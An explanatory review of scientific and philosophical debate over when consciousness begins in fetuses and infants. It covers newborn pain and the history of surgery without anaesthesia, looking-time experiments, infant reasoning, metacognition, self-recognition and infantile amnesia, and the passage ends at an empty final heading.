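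Fetal behaviour gives little indication of when consciousness begins. Reissland (2026), in *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, interprets fetal movements and changes of facial expression as elements of conscious states, whereas Lagercrantz and Changeux regard most fetal movements as preprogrammed and controlled from below the cortex. Between 23 and 28 weeks, a fetus gradually stops reacting to a vibration as it is repeated and reacts again to a new one, but this kind of learning can happen without awareness, so it does not settle the disagreement.

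### Birth: waking up

On another view, the fetus has much of the brain needed for consciousness but is not awake. Lagercrantz and Changeux argue that it is almost continuously asleep, and partly sedated by low oxygen in its blood and by sleep-inducing chemicals from the placenta. When researchers pinched fetal sheep, the animals became less active instead of waking.

Birth separates the baby from the placenta and the sedatives it supplies. Stress hormones surge, and a cluster of brainstem cells releases noradrenaline, a chemical that raises alertness. In newborn rats, the brain's turnover of noradrenaline doubles or triples. A human baby typically stays awake and wide-eyed for about two hours after delivery before falling asleep again. Scientific American's *When Does Consciousness Arise?* describes this as the moment when the baby "wakes up and begins to experience life".

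Sal-Sarria and colleagues reply that organised brain activity and responses to stimulation are present well before birth. But the brain is also active during sleep, so this activity alone doesn't show that a fetus is conscious. The possibility of dreams is a more serious difficulty, because fetuses spend much of their time in active sleep, which corresponds to the REM sleep in which adults often dream. Nobody knows whether fetuses or infants dream, but if fetuses do, their first experiences could come before they ever wake.

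Premature babies also complicate the birth view. A baby born at 30 weeks has much the same brain as a fetus of 30 weeks, yet only the baby has been through birth. *Sleep–wake regulation in preterm and term infants* found that preterm infants spend up to 97 per cent of their time asleep, so leaving the womb does not make them alert for long. In their few waking moments, however, some open their eyes and make brief eye contact. Lagercrantz and Changeux think these infants have a low level of consciousness, comparable to a rat's or a mouse's, and doubt that babies born before 26 weeks have even that. On their account, consciousness therefore requires a sufficiently connected brain as well as birth.

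### The first months, or after the first birthday

Claims that consciousness begins in the first months after birth rest mainly on the markers of consciousness, several of which researchers have found in babies by five months. Frohlich and Bayne think it plausible that infants have brief periods of consciousness from birth or soon after, but they note that nobody has yet observed the behavioural markers in their cluster at birth. The claim that consciousness begins by five months is compatible with the claim that it begins after 24 weeks of pregnancy, because the first gives a latest date and the second an earliest date.

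Consciousness may instead begin around or after the first birthday. *Consciousness in the cradle* says supporters of this view think consciousness needs cognitive abilities that babies lack for at least their first year. In 2003, the psychologists Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes argued for a late date, linking consciousness to a child's understanding of minds. The frontal cortex, which supports planning and reflection, also develops slowly. Its density of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, peaks at about 15 months, compared with about three months in sensory areas.

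These facts about the frontal cortex support a late date for the start of consciousness only if experience requires the abilities that develop with that region. Most of the disagreement about dates therefore comes from disagreement about which theory of consciousness is right.

### What the theories imply for a newborn

According to higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious only if the person in that state represents being in it. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, the representation is a thought, so a baby would feel hungry only if it could think, in some form, that it was hungry. Newborns do not seem to have any concept of their own mental states. The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that they may therefore have no conscious experiences. He thinks people commonly believe otherwise because, when they imagine being a baby, they imagine conscious experiences.

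Other higher-order theorists avoid this conclusion by requiring only simpler representations of one's own mental states. *Are Infants Conscious?* (Passos-Ferreira, 2023) describes two such proposals. Rocco Gennaro argues that babies acquire simple concepts of wanting and perceiving within their first year, which would allow simple thoughts about their own states. Uriah Kriegel argues that an experience can represent itself without any concepts, which even a newborn might manage. Higher-order theory is therefore compatible with consciousness beginning at birth or well after it, depending on how simple the required representation can be.

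Global workspace theory also leaves the date open, because it does not specify how widely or how quickly information must spread through the brain. Lagercrantz and Changeux use it to conclude that newborns have "basic or minimal consciousness". They note that long-range connections between the hemispheres form at about 34 weeks and that sounds and other stimuli already activate parts of the frontal cortex in young infants. The late brain wave that Kouider recorded in infants supports a later date of five months, the youngest age he tested. If the workspace needs a mature frontal cortex, consciousness would begin even later.

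Recurrent processing theory holds that an experience arises when signals loop back within sensory areas of the cortex instead of only travelling forward. Because these areas mature early, supporters of the theory have tended to accept that newborns are conscious. A masking experiment has made that conclusion harder to defend. When four dots appear around an object just after it is shown, adults often fail to see it. Nakashima and colleagues found in 2021 that the dots do not have this effect on babies under seven months. If the dots, like other masks, work by disrupting feedback loops, these babies may be unaffected because they do not yet have the loops. The theory would then imply that they detect an object that adults miss, but have no visual experience of it.

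In *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* (2024), Passos-Ferreira sets out three possible responses. Young babies may have no visual experience, the theory may be wrong, or babies may have the early loops that vision requires but lack the later ones, from the frontal and parietal lobes, that the mask disrupts. She thinks the third would suit the theory's supporters best but calls it somewhat speculative. The experiment is only about vision, and a baby without visual experience could still feel cold or taste milk.

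Integrated information theory is the most favourable to the view that newborns are conscious. It identifies consciousness with integrated information, measured by φ (phi), which is the information in a system as a whole beyond what its parts contain separately. Among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. A newborn's brain almost certainly has some integrated information, so the theory implies that the newborn is conscious, though probably less so than an adult. But the theory allows even a thermostat a little consciousness, so it could hardly exclude newborns. It also doesn't identify a stage of pregnancy at which consciousness begins.

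### Passos-Ferreira's case for newborn consciousness

Claudia Passos-Ferreira, a philosopher at New York University, argues that the evidence taken together favours consciousness at birth. Like other researchers, she looks in babies for markers of consciousness established in adults. She then asks what would best explain any she finds.

Pain is her main example, and she supports it with a general test from the philosopher Michael Tye. Tye proposes that flexible behaviour is a sign of consciousness, because a reflex produces a fixed response while a creature with experiences can adjust what it does. Newborns pass this test because they learn, turn towards new things, and stop sucking if the milk is too hot. But the test is fairly easy to pass. Of the living things Tye considers, only plants and protozoa clearly fail, and he regards caterpillars as borderline.

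Passos-Ferreira then reviews theories of consciousness, most of which imply that newborns are conscious or at least allow it. She argues that the exceptions are too demanding, since it is implausible that seeing red or feeling an itch requires a thought about seeing or itching. This argument matters more than the number of theories that support her view. Several of them attribute consciousness to newborns only because they attribute it to almost everything, and the number would not persuade someone who already accepts a demanding higher-order theory. She claims only a "presumptive case", which further evidence could overturn.

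In her 2024 paper, she adds brain evidence, counting the tone test, the resting brain networks and the attentional blink in favour of newborn consciousness, and the masking results as a possible challenge. The favourable evidence is weaker than she suggests, because the newborn tone study failed its planned test and the attentional blink results come from babies several months old. She strengthens her case by observing that researchers who link consciousness to cognition used to deny that newborns were conscious, but some have changed their minds as evidence of early frontal activity has accumulated.

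### What researchers believe

Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers surveyed people at two conferences in 2025, one on infant consciousness in New York and one on the science of consciousness in Crete. Of the 247 who responded, 75 per cent said that newborns are typically conscious, 9 per cent said they are not, and 16 per cent were agnostic or gave another answer. Philosophers were more likely to say yes (83 per cent) than neuroscientists (66 per cent).

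The survey also asked when consciousness first develops. The right-hand column of the table shows the answers of the 34 respondents who had written about both infants and consciousness.

| When consciousness begins | All respondents | Had written on both subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 weeks of pregnancy | 13% | 9% |
| Around or after 24 weeks of pregnancy | 44% | 44% |
| At birth | 10% | 15% |
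| Before 6 months of age | 13% | 18% |
| Around or after 6 months of age | 6% | 6% |
| Agnostic or other | 14% | 9% |

Only 16 respondents said consciousness begins at six months of age or later, while 32 said it begins before 24 weeks of pregnancy. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers point out that *Consciousness in the cradle* did not include dates that early among its candidate answers. Most respondents credited newborns with sensations (87 per cent) and with emotions or other feelings (also 87 per cent), but only 24 per cent credited them with conscious thought.

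That 87 per cent is larger than the 75 per cent who had said that newborns are conscious at all, so some people must have credited newborns with sensations after declining to call them conscious. The question was what sorts of experience a newborn has, which may have led doubters to answer as if newborns had some. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers also did not define terms such as "affective", so respondents may have understood them differently.

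Only about one in five of the people registered for the conferences responded to the survey, and those who find infant consciousness plausible may have been more willing to answer. Few clinicians took part. The survey adds no new evidence about babies, and professionals have agreed on mistaken views about newborns before. It is still useful for correcting claims about what researchers believe, which is what Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers intended.

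### Surgery without anaesthesia

Until the 1980s, many clinicians believed that newborns could not feel pain because their nervous systems were too immature, and that their cries and movements were reflexes. Frohlich and Bayne note that it was not uncommon for surgeons in that decade to operate on infants without anaesthesia. Others used very little, often with a drug that paralysed the baby and kept it from showing distress.

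Trials by the paediatrician K. J. S. Anand and his colleagues helped end the practice. In 1987 they reported on 16 premature babies who needed an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. All received nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and a paralysing drug. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid. The babies without fentanyl had much larger hormonal stress responses and more complications after the operation.

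Anand and Paul Hickey published a second trial in 1992, with 45 newborns undergoing heart surgery. None of the 30 given deep opioid anaesthesia died, while four of the 15 given a lighter combination of drugs did. Both trials were small, but they undermined the main practical reason for withholding strong anaesthetics, the fear that such fragile patients would not survive them.

The trials could not establish that the babies had felt anything. Stress hormones are part of the body's response to injury, and a 20-week fetus releases them when a needle enters its abdomen, several weeks before the thalamus has working connections to the cortex. Still, the babies did better with proper anaesthesia, and surgeons could see this without knowing whether newborns are conscious. Anand and Hickey also reviewed the wider evidence on newborn pain in 1987, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites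 their review among the work that convinced many experts that newborns feel pain.

### Telling pain from nociception

Nociception starts in the skin. When a needle pricks a baby's heel, receptors send a signal to the spinal cord, which can make the foot pull away before the brain is involved. Adults usually feel pain once the signal reaches the brain, but a painkiller can dull the feeling even though the injury remains.

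The signs that nurses can observe are all ambiguous. A baby's heart rate rises after a heel prick, but it also rises with hunger. Clinical scales use a bulging brow and tightly shut eyes to score pain, but babies sometimes make the same face when nothing is hurting them. The cortex can also respond to a painful procedure while the face stays still. The withdrawal reflex is less specific to pain in newborns than in adults, since a light touch can set it off.

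Brain recordings give more direct evidence. They show that the signal reaches a newborn's cortex and that stronger reflexes go with stronger brain responses. Lagercrantz and Changeux report that when preterm babies have a blood test, blood flow increases in the part of the cortex that handles touch, and it increases more in babies who are awake. A reflex confined to the spinal cord would not produce this pattern.

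Goksan and colleagues (2015) compared ten newborns with ten adults in a functional MRI scanner. They poked each participant with a retracting rod, which adults felt as mildly painful. According to Passos-Ferreira, 18 of the 20 brain regions that responded in adults also responded in the newborns. These included regions that process the location and strength of a stimulus, and the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the insula, which are involved in how unpleasant the stimulus feels. The two exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which help give a stimulus its emotional significance.

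A poke of 128 millinewtons, about the weight of 13 grams, also produced a response in the newborns like the one that 512 millinewtons produced in adults. Passos-Ferreira takes this as a sign that newborns have a much lower pain threshold than adults. It might also mean that their nervous systems, like their reflexes, distinguish less sharply between pressure and harm.

The main objection to the study is that these brain regions are not specific to pain. Many of them also respond to a loud noise, a flash or a harmless touch if it is striking enough, so their activity alone doesn't show that a baby is in pain. Other recordings weaken this objection because they show that newborns' brains process harmful and harmless touches differently, though this doesn't prove that the touches feel different to the baby.

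Frohlich and Bayne leave pain out of their case for infant consciousness. They say that researchers have no well-confirmed way to separate pain from nociception in young infants, and first need to know when consciousness of any kind begins. Passos-Ferreira reasons in the opposite direction, from signs of pain to consciousness. Frohlich and Bayne are right that these signs are not enough to show that newborns are conscious, since each could in principle occur without experience. But if there are other reasons to think newborns are conscious, pain is one of the experiences they are most likely to have. The pain pathway is in place, most of the brain regions involved in adult pain respond, and newborns behave as if they are in pain.

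### How clinicians act without knowing

The remaining doubt makes little practical difference to surgery. A surgeon who thought a newborn had only an even chance of feeling the incision would still have ample reason to give an anaesthetic, and the Anand trials provide a medical reason that applies whatever the baby feels. Frohlich and Bayne write that omitting anaesthesia today would count as criminal malpractice.

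Deciding whether to give pain relief is harder for smaller procedures. Newborns in intensive care may need repeated blood tests or a tube in the windpipe, and hospitals still routinely did these without pain relief around the year 2000. Painkillers and anaesthetics can harm a newborn, so clinicians must weigh that risk against pain they can only estimate. The facial scales help them decide, but a baby with a still face may not be comfortable.

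Fetal surgery raises the same problem, with even less evidence. Lagercrantz and Changeux conclude that a sedated, sleeping fetus would not consciously feel pain. Sal-Sarria and colleagues think it probably could by the third trimester, and that doctors therefore have an ethical duty to provide pain relief during invasive procedures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that even some people who reject any link between fetal consciousness and abortion rights accept a duty to reduce possible pain during fetal surgery.

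## What can infants think, remember and know about themselves before they speak?

Only a minority of respondents to the survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers credited newborns with conscious thought. Experiments on infant thinking mostly involve older babies, from about three months to two years, and few are about consciousness. Psychologists usually test whether a baby can keep something in mind when it is out of sight and work anything out from it. Adults often do this without being aware of it, as when a driver leaves room for a cyclist who has just gone behind a van. An experiment can therefore be good evidence that babies think without being evidence that they think consciously.

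### How looking-time experiments work

In a violation-of-expectation experiment, a baby sits on a parent's lap and watches a short scene that ends in one of two ways, one that an adult would find ordinary and one that an adult would find impossible, or at least odd. Researchers time how long the baby looks at each ending before turning away. If babies on average look longer at the odd one, the researchers infer that they expected the other. In many experiments, researchers first repeat a scene until the baby loses interest, which psychologists call habituation, and then see what revives it.

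Looking time is weak evidence of what infants expect, because a long look might reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that researchers can rarely distinguish these experimentally. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) got six-month-olds used to one object and then either showed them a new one or secretly swapped the object for another. The babies looked at other people more after the secret swap, which suggests that it puzzled them. But they looked longer at the display in both cases, so looking time alone could not separate a broken expectation from novelty.

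McMillan and colleagues belong to ManyBabies, a consortium of over 800 researchers who repeat infant experiments across many laboratories. In their first project, 67 laboratories confirmed that babies prefer the sing-song speech adults use with them. Later projects were less successful. In one, 37 laboratories failed to confirm a well-known finding from smaller studies, that babies prefer characters who help others over those who hinder them. The same baby may also respond differently from one session to the next, so researchers can learn more from looking times about groups than about any one child.

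Even a reliable result would not establish that the baby consciously feels surprised, since even a sleeping adult's brain reacts to a changed tone.

### Hidden objects

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied what babies know about objects by watching them search. Nine-month-olds can find a toy hidden in one place, but if they then see someone hide it in a second place, they often still search the first. Piaget concluded that babies this age have only a fragile understanding that objects continue to exist out of sight.

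Looking times suggest a much earlier understanding. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes the best-known example, in which Renée Baillargeon tested babies as young as 3.5 months with a screen that swung up and over like a drawbridge. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through a hidden box. At 3.5 months, though, only babies who had quickly lost interest in the swinging screen beforehand did this. Critics also suggested that babies might simply prefer the larger movement.

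*Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* avoided the drawbridge for this reason. Babies watched a cover close over either an object or an empty space and then open. The researchers measured the babies' pupils, which widen with surprise or mental effort. Babies reacted to an object's unexpected disappearance at 18 months but not at 10 months.

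Piaget's search errors are fairly easy to reconcile with an early understanding of objects, because a baby may know where the toy is and still be unable to resist repeating a reach that worked before. The pupil result is harder to explain that way, since the babies did not have to do anything. Other experiments do find memory for hidden objects in the first year. Behm, Turk-Browne and Kibbe (2025), in *The ubiquity of episodic-like memory during infancy*, describe a task in which two different shapes disappear behind separate screens, and one screen lifts 5 to 10 seconds later. From six months, babies can notice when the shape behind it is the wrong one, and they get better at this over the next year or more.

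Babies seem to start keeping track of objects by kind at about 11 months. If a ball and a toy truck come out from behind a screen one at a time, younger babies do not seem to infer that there are two objects. This ability probably does not depend on words, because monkeys apparently pass a version of the test with foods. Words might still help babies acquire it, since the change comes at around the age of the first words, as de Villiers (2017) notes in *Finding Signatures of Linguistic Reasoning*.

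The most persuasive evidence comes from how babies handle objects. Behm and colleagues describe experiments in which 11-month-olds watched an object appear to float or pass through a wall. About half a minute later, they could choose between that object and a new one. They tended to pick the one they had watched, and they dropped it if it had floated and banged it if it had gone through the wall.

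These babies used a memory of something strange to decide what to do next, so they were thinking by any ordinary standard. They also acted deliberately, which is some evidence that the thought was conscious. By contrast, the drawbridge and vanishing-object experiments show at most that a baby represents something it cannot see.

### Two ways of dealing with number

Babies have two separate capacities for number, and neither involves counting. One, the approximate number system, gives a rough estimate whose error grows with the quantity, so whether babies can tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them. In 2000, Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke found that six-month-olds who had grown bored with pictures of 8 dots looked longer at 16 dots, but could not tell 8 from 12. They varied the size and spacing of the dots so that the babies could not rely on total area.

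Véronique Izard and colleagues reported in 2009 that newborns match numbers across the senses. Babies in their first days of life heard strings of 4 or 12 syllables while looking at pictures of 4 or 12 objects, and looked longer when the numbers matched. They succeeded when the two numbers differed by a ratio of three to one, but failed with 4 and 8.

Parallel individuation keeps track of up to about three objects exactly. In *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts*, Leahy and Carey (2020) describe an experiment in which ten-month-olds watch someone drop crackers one by one into two buckets. Those who see three go into one bucket and two into the other crawl to the one with three. Lisa Feigenson, Susan Carey and Marc Hauser, who first reported this in 2002, also found that babies chose at random between two crackers and four. A rough estimate should have been enough, because 2 to 4 is the same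 ratio as 8 to 16. The babies seem to have followed individual crackers and lost track after three.

A baby who crawls to the fuller bucket is comparing two quantities it can no longer see, which is a simple kind of thought. This thought may also be conscious, because the baby is acting on purpose. The dot experiments are weaker evidence, since the visual system could register roughly how many dots there are without the baby thinking about them. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) argues that infants are born with some concepts as well as senses, and that development later adds qualitatively new concepts. Exact large numbers are a good candidate for a new concept, because infants can't tell nine from ten with either of their early number capacities.

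### Tight and loose fit

Languages divide up space in different ways. English speakers use *in* both for an apple in a bowl and for a cassette in its case. Korean speakers use the verb *kkita*, which means to fit things tightly together, for putting the cassette in its case or a ring on a finger, but not for putting the apple in the bowl. If children learned such categories from words, babies in English-speaking homes would have no reason to separate tight fits from loose ones.

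In 2004, Susan Hespos and Elizabeth Spelke tested whether five-month-olds from English-speaking homes distinguish a tight fit from a loose one. The babies watched someone repeatedly put one object into another, always with the same kind of fit, until they lost interest. They then looked longer at the other kind. Korean-speaking adults also drew the distinction when they compared such actions, but English-speaking adults did not do so spontaneously.

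Hespos and Spelke compared this with how babies hear speech. Young babies can hear differences between sounds that their own language does not use, but they become less sensitive to them during the first year. On this view, babies already have many of the distinctions that words express, and learning a language teaches them which ones to attend to. English-speaking adults can still see that a ring fits tightly if someone points it out, so they have kept the distinction but stopped noticing it.

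The experiment is good evidence that babies can have a category before they have a word for it. It is weaker evidence of thought, because a tight fit also looks different from a loose one and makes the objects move together, and because Hespos and Spelke link the ability to an understanding of objects that other animals share. The babies' looking times do not show whether they were aware of the distinction.

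### Reasoning by elimination

A disjunctive syllogism is an inference by elimination, in which one concludes B from "A or B" and "not A". In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues looked for this inference in babies of 12 and 19 months, who knew few words.

The babies watched animated scenes with two objects whose tops were identical, such as an umbrella and a doll. A screen hid both objects, and a cup scooped up one of them, with only its top showing, so nobody could tell which it was. Then the screen came down to reveal the umbrella, which meant the doll had to be in the cup. When the cup turned out to contain an umbrella, the 19-month-olds looked for 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 7.7 when it contained the doll. The 12-month-olds averaged 7.6 and 6.2 seconds. Each experiment had 24 babies.

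The babies might only have been reacting to seeing the same object twice in a row. To test this, in another version the umbrella came out from behind the screen and went back, and then either the umbrella or the doll came out. This time the impossible ending showed two different objects, because the doll should have been in the cup. Babies of both ages again looked longer at the impossible ending.

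The researchers also measured how the babies reacted at the moment they could have made the inference. In comparison scenes, the babies had seen which object went into the cup, so they had nothing to infer. The babies' pupils widened more when there was something to infer, and they looked from the visible object to the cup more often, in 71 per cent of trials compared with 50 per cent. Adults showed a similar pattern, but faster.

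Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, think keeping track of objects could produce the same results. A baby who knows that there are two objects in two places, and who sees the umbrella in one of them, can update its picture of the scene by putting the doll in the other. This would not require anything like "or" or "not". They also note that the shift of gaze to the cup was not statistically significant for the 12-month-olds on their own.

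Leahy and Carey offer a still simpler explanation, in which the baby considers only one possibility at a time. When the cup scoops something up, the baby guesses what it is and treats the guess as fact. The guess is wrong about half the time, and the baby has to correct it when the umbrella appears behind the screen. Correcting a guess takes effort, so it would widen the pupils and draw the baby's eyes to the cup. The baby doesn't need to guess in the comparison scenes.

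Leahy and Carey prefer this explanation mainly because much older children do badly on tasks that require keeping more than one possibility in mind. In one task, an experimenter hides one sticker in either of two cups and another in a third cup. Only the third cup is certain to hold a sticker. A child choosing at random would pick it a third of the time, and an adult would always pick it. Two- and three-year-olds pick it about half the time. Their account predicts this, because a child who guesses where the first sticker is and mistakes the guess for knowledge will think two cups are equally safe.

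Children make the same kind of mistake when someone drops a treat into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. At two and a half, almost all hold a hand under only one of the two exits, even after many trials. By their fourth birthday, most cover both from the start. Leahy and Carey suggest that learning words such as "might" and "maybe" could help children represent a possibility as a mere possibility. But they mention a grey parrot named Griffin, who passed a version of the cups test without learning such words.

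Newer infant experiments cast some doubt on the single-guess account. CORDIS's *Infant research uncovers development of human reasoning* describes one in which infants saw only the top of a hidden object, which could have been any of a varying number of things. The researchers concluded from the babies' pupils that 14-month-olds represent several possibilities at once. In *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, infants worked out by elimination which object was hidden and used the answer to learn which object a character preferred. They could have done this equally well with a correct second guess, so this experiment does not decide between the explanations.

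All three explanations imply that one-year-olds think, since even a baby who guesses and then corrects itself has to keep an absent object in mind and revise its idea of what is there. The explanations differ on whether this thought has a logical structure. Pupils widen with mental effort, which in adults often accompanies conscious thinking, but they also widen for other reasons. The findings are therefore only slight evidence that the babies' reasoning was conscious.

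### Other people's mistaken beliefs

In the usual false-belief task, a child watches a doll put a toy in one place and leave, then watches someone else move the toy. The child then has to say where the doll will look for it. Children start to answer correctly at around four, according to *Actions do not speak louder than words* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020). Because the questions are spoken, younger children might understand the doll's mistake but have trouble with the wording.

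In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested whether infants understand false beliefs without asking them any questions. They showed 15-month-olds an actor who left a toy in one box and did not see it move to another. The babies looked longer when she reached for the box where the toy really was than when she reached for the one where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the babies expected her to act on her false belief.

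*Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* proposes that the babies had no expectation about what the actor believed. Babies take more interest in an event when they see someone else attending to it, and so remember it better. They would have a stronger memory of the toy in the box where the actor saw it, and would look longer at an ending that didn't match that memory.

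A second type of experiment measures where toddlers look before a person acts. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where a person with a false belief was about to search. Later studies have cast doubt on this result. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018), Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues failed to reproduce it with 48 children and again with 78. Two of the original researchers then joined Kampis, Kármán and colleagues for *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), which used the original films with 160 toddlers. Only about half looked to the right place even when they did not have to consider a false belief, so the method could not show whether they understood one.

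*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* reports a ManyBabies study that used new materials to test whether people's eye movements differ depending on whether a character knows where something is. The eye movements of the 703 adults differed, but those of the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated what a character would do to reach a goal. The project did not test the harder question of whether toddlers understand false beliefs, but a toddler who cannot tell knowledge from ignorance is unlikely to understand that someone is mistaken.

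Attempts to repeat Onishi and Baillargeon's type of experiment have had mixed results. In *Testing the stability of theory of mind*, infants performed at chance, and their scores did not predict how well they understood beliefs a few years later. The preschoolers' language skills were related to their performance when they had to answer questions, but not when researchers only tracked their eyes. De Villiers wonders why deaf eight-year-olds with delayed language fail non-verbal tests of false belief if toddlers can pass them.

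It is therefore doubtful that infants understand false beliefs. Even if the original result is right, it would be evidence that babies keep track of what others have seen, and perhaps that they think about other minds. Many researchers who accept the result attribute it to a fast, automatic process that adults also have and do not notice, so it would not be evidence of conscious thought.

### Knowing when one is unsure

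Metacognition is monitoring one's own mental states, for example sensing that one is unsure. Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider, who also led the experiment on briefly shown faces, have studied it in babies who cannot yet talk.

In one experiment, 20-month-olds watched someone hide a toy in one of two boxes and had to point to the right one after a delay. Some of the children had learned that they could look to a parent for help instead of pointing. According to Leahy and Carey, these children asked for help when a curtain had kept them from seeing where the toy went. Children who had seen where it went asked more often the longer they had to wait.

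Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, tested whether younger babies can judge a choice they have already made. Twenty-nine 18-month-olds pointed to the box where they thought a toy was hidden, then searched inside it. The researchers had put the toy in a pocket the babies could not reach. After a three-second delay, babies searched longer if they had chosen the right box. In a second experiment, the box was too hard for the babies to open. They were more likely to ask a parent to open it if they had chosen correctly, and more likely to switch to the other box if they had not.

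With 12-month-olds, the researchers tracked eye movements. A face flashed on one side of a screen for 50 to 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and later reappeared in the same place. Babies who had looked to the correct side waited there longer for it to return. When they had looked to the wrong side, EEG recordings from 44 of the 55 babies showed a signal like the one adults' brains produce after an error, but it came about 400 milliseconds after the eye movement instead of 100. Both effects occurred only with faces shown for at least 200 milliseconds.

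In adults, too, this signal follows errors about things they can report seeing, but not errors about things they cannot. Goupil and Kouider take the similarity as a sign that babies' error monitoring works like that of adults, but the similarity is not much evidence of consciousness. When the faces appeared very briefly, the babies chose the correct side only half the time, as if guessing, so their brains had no information with which to detect a mistake, consciously or not. The researchers also did not find the later signal that appears when adults are aware of an error, though the babies' eye movements might have obscured it.

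Leahy and Carey accept that babies respond to uncertainty but doubt that they have any idea of being uncertain. A faint memory may make a child hesitate, and the child may learn that asking for help is useful after hesitating. Goupil and Kouider themselves suggest that the monitoring relies on simple computations, and similar behaviour occurs in rats. According to *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, children can explicitly judge their own knowledge at three if asked in the right way.

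The experiments are good evidence that one-year-olds use information about the quality of their own memories and decisions. On an undemanding higher-order theory, that might be enough to make some of their mental states conscious. This would not satisfy someone who thinks consciousness requires a thought such as "I am not sure", because no baby in these experiments had to think anything about itself.

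### From the body to the mirror

Newborns seem to treat their own touch differently from someone else's. When something brushes a newborn's cheek, the baby turns towards it and opens its mouth. This is called the rooting reflex. Philippe Rochat and Susan Hespos found in 1997 that full-term newborns did this more when an experimenter touched their cheek than when their own hand did. When a baby touches its own cheek, the touch produces a feeling in both the hand and the cheek, which the baby could use to tell its own touch from someone else's.

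In *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026) tried a similar test with 27 babies born between 24 and 35 weeks. They expected the babies to root more to the experimenter's finger than to their own hand, but the babies opened their mouths or put out their tongues for 36 per cent of the time with their own hand and 25 per cent with the finger.

Touraton and colleagues interpret any difference between the touches as early self-awareness. But the experimenter had to move the baby's hand and slid it along the cheek, whereas the finger only tapped the corner of the mouth, so the babies might have been responding to a different kind of touch. The team also added ten babies after a borderline result in the first nineteen, which makes a chance finding more likely.

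Even the full-term result shows only that the baby's nervous system distinguishes the two sources of touch. Any animal that moves has to do something like this, and it does not require thought. Researchers sometimes call this ability an implicit or ecological sense of self. If newborns are conscious, their own bodies may feel different to them from everything else, but a reflex that differs between the two kinds of touch is not evidence that newborns are conscious.

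Recognising oneself in a mirror is a greater achievement. Touraton and colleagues say it begins at about 14 months, somewhat earlier than the usual figure of 18 months, and that by age two children may look embarrassed in front of a mirror. A toddler who sees paint on its face in the mirror and wipes it off must connect the reflection with a body it normally feels from the inside. This is good evidence that the toddler is thinking about itself, and because the action is deliberate, the thought is probably conscious.

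Failing the mirror test is much weaker evidence than passing it. Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported in 2011 that hardly any of 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and six years touched the mark, though the older ones could presumably talk about themselves. A child may recognise its reflection but not care about the mark, or may not know what the watching adults want.

### Why nobody remembers being a baby

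Most adults remember nothing from before the age of about three, and little from the next few years. Psychologists call this infantile amnesia. It might arise because babies do not form lasting memories of events, or because the memories exist but adults cannot retrieve them.

Babies remember some things. Behm and colleagues describe experiments in which a ribbon ties a baby's ankle to a mobile, so that kicking makes the mobile move. Three-month-olds may kick at the same mobile again up to three days later. But they need 12 to 30 minutes of practice to learn this, and the learning resembles the conditioning found in many animals, so the later kicking does not establish that they remember the earlier occasion.

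Copying an action after a delay is better evidence. After watching an adult do something new with an object for 20 to 30 seconds, 12-month-olds can copy it the next day, but 6-month-olds cannot. Adults with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores memories of events, can still learn new habits and skills, but they fail this kind of test as though they had never seen the action. The one-year-olds therefore seem to use a type of memory that adults usually experience as conscious recall. Behm and colleagues call it "episodic-like" because a baby cannot say whether remembering feels like anything.

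In *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants*, Yates and colleagues (2025) showed awake babies photographs in a functional MRI scanner, and a little later showed them an old photograph beside a new one. A baby who looked more at the old one presumably remembered it. In babies of about one and older, the hippocampus had been more active when they first saw the photographs they later remembered. Babies can therefore store individual memories at an age from which adults recall nothing. The researchers conclude that adults probably can't recall infancy in large part because they can't retrieve the memories.

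That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, in which the babies had to remember a picture for only a minute or two. The evidence that such memories can last for years comes from rodents, which also forget their early lives. According to *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting*, researchers have recovered lost infant memories in adult rodents with strong reminders, or by using light to reactivate the cells that had stored them, a technique that can't be used in people.

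Adults may fail to reach early memories because their view of the world has changed so much. Tristan Yates told Scientific American, in *We Make Memories as Babies* (2025), that even the move from crawling to walking alters it completely. Language may be another obstacle. In 2002, Gabrielle Simcock and Harlene Hayne reported on two- and three-year-olds who had played with a machine that seemed to shrink toys. Six months or a year later, none of the children used words they had learned since then to describe the machine, although they had learned many. Gwynn Morris and Lynne Baker-Ward found in 2007 that some children can put an old memory into new words, though. Language cannot be the whole explanation, because rats have infantile amnesia too.

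The fact that adults don't remember infancy is not evidence that infants are unconscious. People given a sedative such as midazolam before a medical procedure may talk to the doctor throughout and remember none of it the next day.

### Gopnik's lantern

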